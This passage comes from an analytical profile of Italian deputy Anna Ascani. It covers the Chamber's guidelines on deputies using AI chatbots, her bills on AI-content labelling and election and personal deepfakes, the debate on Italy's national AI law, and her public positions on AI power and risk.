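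Deputies should also disclose when they have generated public content with AI, and always label deepfakes and other synthetic material. The committee invites each deputy to adopt an office policy for training and guiding assistants. It recommends an ordinary search engine for photographs and well-known facts, partly to save the water and energy that data centres consume. One deputy's searches save very little of either, and the stronger reason is that a search leads straight to a source, while a chatbot's answer still needs checking against one.

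### Example: an assistant drafts a parliamentary question

Suppose a deputy wants to ask the health minister about long waiting times at a hospital, after a nurse has written to her in confidence. She asks her assistant, who has a public chatbot open, to prepare a written question, which is a deputy's formal request for information from the government.

He starts with the region's waiting times, which a search engine can find without AI if the region publishes them. He doesn't give the chatbot the nurse's letter or the deputy's plan to file the question just before a regional vote. He also withholds the draft, because it is confidential until she tables it.

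The assistant can still ask the chatbot about public matters, such as which national rules set maximum waiting times. A precise request would specify the type of treatment and the period, and ask for the official source of each rule. He can then look up each measure the chatbot cites in Normattiva, the state's free database of legislation, and remove any that does not exist or no longer applies. The guidelines rule out invented citations in parliamentary questions, among other things, according to Zazoom's *IA e Parlamento istruzioni per l’uso* (2026).

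He then writes the question, and the deputy reads it, changes what she disagrees with and signs it, which makes her responsible for all of it. Whether she should disclose the chatbot's part depends on how much it contributed. The August draft required transparency where AI had a significant effect on material for outside use, which would probably not cover a list of laws that the assistant checked himself. If the office illustrates the announcement with an AI-made picture of a crowded ward, the picture needs a label.

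The confidentiality rule stops assistants from using a public chatbot in the way that would save them the most time, which is to paste in a draft and ask for improvements. A secure tool inside the Chamber would solve this. The 2024 call covered questions to the government as well as bills, but MSE's first drafting module handles amendments. Until the Chamber offers something similar for questions, busy assistants will be tempted to ignore the rule.

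### Force, compliance and public access

Press accounts differ on how strict the guidelines are. The Zazoom summary about invented citations describes them as prohibitions, while Zazoom's *Il vademecum per i deputati su come usare l'Ai* (2026) describes advice to deputies on what to withhold from chatbots. For deputies, "advice" is more accurate, because the committee's power to issue guidelines concerns the offices that produce documentation, and none of its listed functions allows it to discipline an elected member. Ascani's emphasis on culture, knowledge and awareness also suggests advice. She is relying on persuasion, which is realistic because deputies answer to no superior, but it will work least well on those who care least about the risks.

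Compliance rests mainly with the users. The 18 questions are a self-check, and the office policy makes deputies responsible for their own staff. The president of the Chamber reviews whether questions to the government are admissible, on grounds such as the government's competence and the protection of people's reputations, but this review would not reveal that an assistant had pasted a confidential draft into a chatbot. The committee relies on personal responsibility. People remain responsible for the content even where AI helped to produce it, according to Zazoom's *Controllo umano e autori sempre responsabili dei contenuti* (2026). This works for a false citation, because opponents or journalists can find it and hold it against the deputy who signed the document, but a leak of confidential material may never be discovered, in which case nobody is held responsible.

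The committee's practice fits its principles least well on public access. It published the 2024 report openly, with an English version, and the report said that decisions about AI should be public and open to democratic control. But the guidelines went onto the Chamber's internal portal, as Briotti reports, so in the first days the public had to rely on the press for their contents. Voters have an interest in knowing what standard their deputy is supposed to meet, as Ascani argued in her own book on accountability. The committee can reply that it wrote the guidelines for deputies and assistants, and L'Italiano's *Il vademecum per i deputati su come usare l’Ai* (2026) presents them as a manual for those readers. Still, releasing the text would do little harm, since advice on protecting secrets need not contain any. Amici's *IA, arriva il vademecum per i deputati* (2026) reports Fontana's hope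 that the work will be a point of reference for foreign parliaments, and releasing the text would help them too.

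## Bills and public positions on AI law

Ascani is the first signatory of three bills on AI-made content, all presented while she was in opposition. Any Italian deputy can propose a bill, but few bills become law without the majority's support. Her opponents mostly argue that two general laws already do what she wants, or soon will. These are the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, and Law 132/2025, Italy's national AI law, which supplements it.

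### Labels on AI-made content

On 25 October 2023, Ascani and 19 other deputies presented bill 1514, *Disposizioni per assicurare la trasparenza nella pubblicazione e diffusione di contenuti*. They argued that AI-generated material made it harder to check sources, protect copyright and fight disinformation, and that users should be able to recognise such material immediately. They did not want to wait for Europe to finish its own rules.

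The bill would require anyone responsible for publishing AI-made content, in any medium, to put a visible label and notice at its beginning and end, with the suggested wording "AI made". The content would also need a watermark that lets people or software trace its origin. AGCOM, the communications regulator, would have 60 days to write the detailed rules, including ways to report and remove unlabelled material, and would impose the penalties.

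The bill's main weakness was its scope, which covered all editorial content, including text, that AI had created "in whole or in part". A newspaper might have to label an article because a chatbot had drafted one paragraph, and readers who see a label everywhere soon stop noticing it. The narrower AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes but exempts AI-written text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Ascani's rule would have been simpler to apply, since nobody would need to establish how much reviewing had taken place.

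There is no sign that bill 1514 ever came to a vote. Ascani reused its labelling clause, almost word for word, in her next bill.

### The bill on election deepfakes

Bill 2212, Ascani, Braga and colleagues' *Modifica alla legge 4 aprile 1956, n. 212, e altre disposizioni* (2025), followed on 23 January 2025 and had 25 signatories. Its introduction gives two main examples of the danger. In 2024 Elon Musk shared a fake recording of Kamala Harris, then a US presidential candidate, calling herself "the ultimate diversity hire". That December, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election because of online manipulation.

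Both examples are imperfect matches for the bill. The Harris recording came from a parody video. The video's maker challenged one of the three Californian laws that Ascani cites as precedents, and a federal judge blocked that law in October 2024 on free-speech grounds. The Romanian case was largely about the covert promotion of one candidate on TikTok, and a ban on deceptive AI content would not stop fake accounts from promoting a genuine video.

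The bill would have added eight articles to Italy's 1956 law on election propaganda. From the day the authorities called an election or referendum, it would have banned anyone from creating or spreading deceptive AI-made content aimed at voters. The ban would have covered material about politicians, candidates and parties, and anything else that could sway the campaign through false representations. It would have applied to all elections, from town councils to the European Parliament. The bill defined a video or recording as deceptive if people could reasonably take it for genuine and neither its quality nor its source showed that it was fake.

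The articles on labels and watermarks are confusing. One paragraph requires labels on the same deceptive content that the bill bans, and the next requires them on AI-made content in general, without mentioning politics. Ascani probably meant that a clearly labelled video is lawful because it no longer deceives anyone, but the bill should have stated this.

AGCOM could fine offenders and order internet providers to block domain names and IP addresses, including future ones that led to the same content. It could also order public notices that the content was false. Anyone who spread such material to distort a campaign or its result would face one to four years in prison.

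Broadcasters and streaming programmes could show deceptive content for education, information or political satire. Newspapers, magazines and news sites could also publish it. Both had to state clearly and at all times that the material might not be genuine. Neither exception covered private individuals who posted satire on social media, so they would have had to argue that nobody could reasonably believe the video. This seems to be an oversight, because the introduction stresses the need to protect parody and satire.

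### Example: a faked video of a mayoral candidate

Suppose a town elects its mayor on a Sunday and Monday. At nine on the Thursday before, a candidate finds an AI-generated video of herself on a social network. In it, she appears to promise a builder a permit in return for money.

She asks the platform to remove the video, giving its exact web address, and sends the same request to AGCOM with supporting documents. The platform has 24 hours to act. If it has done nothing by nine on Friday, AGCOM can issue an interim order through a shortened procedure, without first hearing the platform or the person who posted the video. If AGCOM sends the order at noon, the platform has to comply by half past twelve, though it can complain afterwards.

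In this example, the procedure removes the video almost two days before voting starts. But the bill sets no deadline for AGCOM's decision, and a forger could wait until Saturday morning to post the video, so that the platform's 24 hours run out when people are already voting.

If a platform ignores the order, AGCOM could tell internet providers to block its domain name, but for a large social network that would cut off millions of users because of one video. Blocking works better against a small site set up to spread fakes. Italy already blocks pirated football broadcasts this way, also with a 30-minute limit, and in October 2024 that system mistakenly blocked part of Google Drive.

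The candidate might also falsely claim that a genuine video is fake. AGCOM would then have to decide quickly without hearing the other side, and a successful complaint after the election would come too late.

### The majority's objections

On 18 February 2026 the Chamber's constitutional affairs committee recommended rejecting the bill. The transport and telecommunications committee raised the most detailed objections in its opinion, which appears in the version printed for the floor, Ascani, Braga and colleagues' *Modifica alla legge 4 aprile 1956, n. 212, e altre disposizioni* (2026). It shared the bill's aims but thought the bill conflicted with European and national law. The committee on economic activities also opposed the bill, while the culture committee had no objection.

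The transport committee's first concern was duplication. The AI Act already requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, so two sets of labelling rules could apply to the same video. Ascani's definitions also differed from the Act's and were in some cases stricter. She referred to "internationally recognised" standards, which left important details to technical practice, and she took no account of the European bodies that write standards for the Act. These are good objections, although the majority could have met most of them by amending the text.

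The committee also noted that the AI Act treats systems that influence voters as high-risk and sets special requirements for them. This argument is less convincing, because the category covers only systems intended for that purpose, and a forger can use an ordinary video generator. Giovanni Maiorano of Brothers of Italy told the Chamber that the Act would be fully operational in August 2026, in time for the next elections (Camera dei deputati, 2026). The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, probably after Italy's next general election (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

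The committee also objected to the choice of regulator. Law 132/2025 makes the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency the national authorities for AI, and the committee feared that AGCOM's new powers would clash with theirs and with those of the EU's AI Office. The law also tasks the government with writing further rules, including penalties and powers to stop unlawful AI content. But both national agencies answer to the government, whereas AGCOM is independent. Voters would have good reason to distrust a government agency that removed videos about opposition candidates during a campaign.

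The majority had a stronger case against the new crime. Under Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, spreading deepfakes of a person without their consent carries one to five years in prison if it causes them unjust harm. The law also increased the penalty for using deception to interfere with people's political rights when the deception involves AI. The offence Ascani proposed would have covered some additional cases, such as a fake that distorts a campaign without harming anyone in particular, but most serious cases were already crimes.

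### Her answer and the debate on the floor

Ascani replied during the 2026 referendum campaign in Sesto's interview for Il Sole 24 Ore, *Ascani (Pd): 'Vote 2027, sanctions are needed'*. She argued that the new crime was not enough because a trial takes much longer than an election campaign, and that her bill would work faster. She worried more about foreign powers than about individuals. She said that deputies in the majority shared her concern, but that the government had offered no dialogue and the only amendments proposed deleting parts of the bill.

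Her point about speed is the best argument for the bill, but it supports only the AGCOM procedure. The prison sentence would have depended on the same slow courts, and foreign agents would rarely appear before them. She could have dropped the prison sentence and met one of the majority's better objections without weakening the bill much.

The Chamber debated the bill on 20 February. The rapporteur, Paolo Emilio Russo, submitted his report in writing, and the government's representative declined to speak. Maiorano thanked Ascani for raising the subject and called his party's objections technical, not ideological. Ascani did not speak, but her PD colleague Andrea Casu defended the bill. He admitted that it was already dated and "partly superseded", but said it was no less urgent. The party was preparing amendments to bring it into line with the newer laws.

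The bill's articles and amendments were before the Chamber again on 11 March, according to Camera dei deputati's *Allegato A* (2026). The result of any final vote is unclear, but the bill had not become law by May, when Ascani presented another.

### A third bill and a political pact

Bill 2927 of 11 May 2026, Ascani and colleagues' *Disposizioni per la tutela dell'identità personale contro la diffusione di immagini*, would protect anyone, not only politicians, from deepfakes at any time. PD secretary Elly Schlein is the second signatory. Platforms would have two hours to remove sexual or nude deepfakes after a properly documented request and 24 hours to remove other unlawful ones. AGCOM could again issue orders that platforms must carry out within 30 minutes.

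Ascani and her colleagues seem to have learned from the objections to the election bill. They adopted the AI Act's definition of a deepfake and justified the choice of AGCOM by its existing role as Italy's coordinator for the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. They also proposed administrative penalties instead of another criminal offence. But they still referred to unspecified international requirements for labels.

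The case for the bill is that existing remedies are slow or designed for other problems. Victims can report a crime or seek an urgent civil order. For intimate images, they can also turn to the data protection authority, which must act within 48 hours, but no equivalent procedure exists for other deepfakes. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with reports promptly but sets no precise deadline. Very short deadlines could lead platforms to remove lawful videos to avoid a penalty.

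In July 2026 the majority and opposition reached a fair-play agreement to keep deepfakes out of political debate, according to il Giornale's *Patto Schlein-Meloni contro l'Ai in campagna elettorale* (2026). This supports Ascani's remark that politicians on both sides were worried, but a pact between parties does not address foreign interference, which was her main concern.

### The national AI law

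The Chamber approved the government's AI bill in June 2025 by 136 votes to 94, with five abstentions. The PD voted against it. The Senate gave final approval on 17 September (Senato, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025), and the bill became Law 132/2025.

Ascani spoke in the final debate, and Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a dossier from her party's group in the Chamber, quotes much of her speech. She said that technology is not neutral, because someone decides how it works, so the PD had pressed for transparency about algorithms and how they are trained. She said she could not understand why the government kept refusing to include this principle in the law's definitions. She asked whether it was answering to Italian citizens or to some friend outside Europe who tries to lay down the law through his own social network, an evident reference to Musk.

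She offered no evidence for that suggestion. A simpler explanation is that the law takes its definitions of AI systems and models from the AI Act, and adding to them would have made Italian law differ from European law. The law also includes transparency among its general principles. Ascani could reply that a general principle gives companies little to comply with, but a specific duty would have fixed that better than a new definition. The PD's dossier does not give the government's reasons.

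Her second theme was European ownership. She wanted the EU's 27 member states to invest together in a European cloud and European language models. She warned that Italy could otherwise only choose which foreign "empire" to be a colony of. She had made a similar argument about submarine cables in 2021. The obvious objection is that public bodies would provide worse services if they had to use weaker European systems. An Italian law could also only help fund a European cloud, not create one.

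The PD complained that Law 132/2025 provided almost no money for AI, and contrasted this with €100 billion in France. The comparison is misleading because most of the French money was private investment. The Italian law also allows up to €1 billion of existing venture-capital funds to be invested in AI and related technologies. But the PD was right that the law gave public offices no extra money or staff to adopt AI.

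Ascani said that AI could help reduce workplace deaths but that the law contained no trace of this. That is an exaggeration, because under the law AI should improve working conditions and protect workers' physical and mental integrity, although there is no programme for doing so. She also warned that AI could replace creative workers. She said the majority had been open to stronger copyright protection until the government refused. The majority also rejected a PD amendment on administrative procedures.

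Her party won some changes to the law. The cybersecurity agency must give priority to Italian and European organisations when it develops AI, and the law includes support for small and medium-sized companies. The Chamber also deleted a requirement to keep certain data on servers in Italy, which the PD considered too vague to guarantee security. All parliamentary groups supported that deletion, according to the Senato (2025).

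Another successful PD amendment established that the law should add no obligations beyond those in European rules, a principle the party called indispensable for development. This is awkward for Ascani, because her own election bill, already before the Chamber, would have imposed stricter labelling duties than the AI Act. She could argue that elections deserve an exception, but her party had helped write the majority's objection to extra rules into law.

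### Concentration of power

Ascani spoke again about the control of AI on 18 November 2026 at the World e-Parliament Conference, a forum on technology in parliaments, held at the European Parliament in Brussels. L'Opinionista's *Intelligenza artificiale, Ascani a Bruxelles* (2026) reported the speech the next morning, and Aise's *World e-Parliament Conference* gave a fuller account three days later. The reports share the same quotations, and Radiocor attributes its account to a press release, so they show what she wanted to emphasise more than how the audience responded.

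Ascani said that a few companies in a few countries hold much of the data, computing power and talent that determine how AI develops. She proposed strong universities and "solid public research" so that knowledge does not remain concentrated in private laboratories.

Public research would help in some ways, because independent scientists can test companies' claims, train people and work on problems that offer little profit. But universities need computing power too, and they struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay. Unless their budgets were much larger, they would understand the leading systems better but not gain much control over them. Ascani's 2025 proposal for joint European investment addresses that problem more directly, and stricter competition law would too.

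The speech also covered education, women and work. Ascani argued that protecting young people is only half the task and that the other half belongs to schools, which need investment in teachers above all. She called for action against deepfakes, equal access to technology for women and efforts to reduce bias in the sources that AI uses. She also said that a person must be responsible for decisions where people's rights are at stake. An official could formally meet this requirement by approving whatever a system recommends, so it protects people only if the official has the time, knowledge and authority to disagree.

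### Views on AI risk

Ascani mainly discusses the risks of people and companies using AI to deceive voters, humiliate women with fake images, replace workers or gain too much power. She has made no known statement on catastrophic risks from AI, such as a global disaster, or on humans losing control of it. Her bills do not address these dangers, and they do not appear in the published accounts of her 2025 and 2026 speeches.

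The nearest thing to a warning about AI escaping control came from Casu when he defended Ascani's election bill. He quoted the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who compared AI to a volcano that people build themselves and warned of "very serious systemic risks" from its misuse, since it can run power grids and nuclear plants. Floridi's warning was still more about misuse than about loss of control.

Her silence on such risks leaves open whether she would support limits on the most powerful AI systems, as opposed to rules on how people use them. It does not show that she thinks the risks are small. She has worked on elections, personal images and Parliament's own tools, where the more immediate harms are easier to see and an Italian deputy has more power to act.
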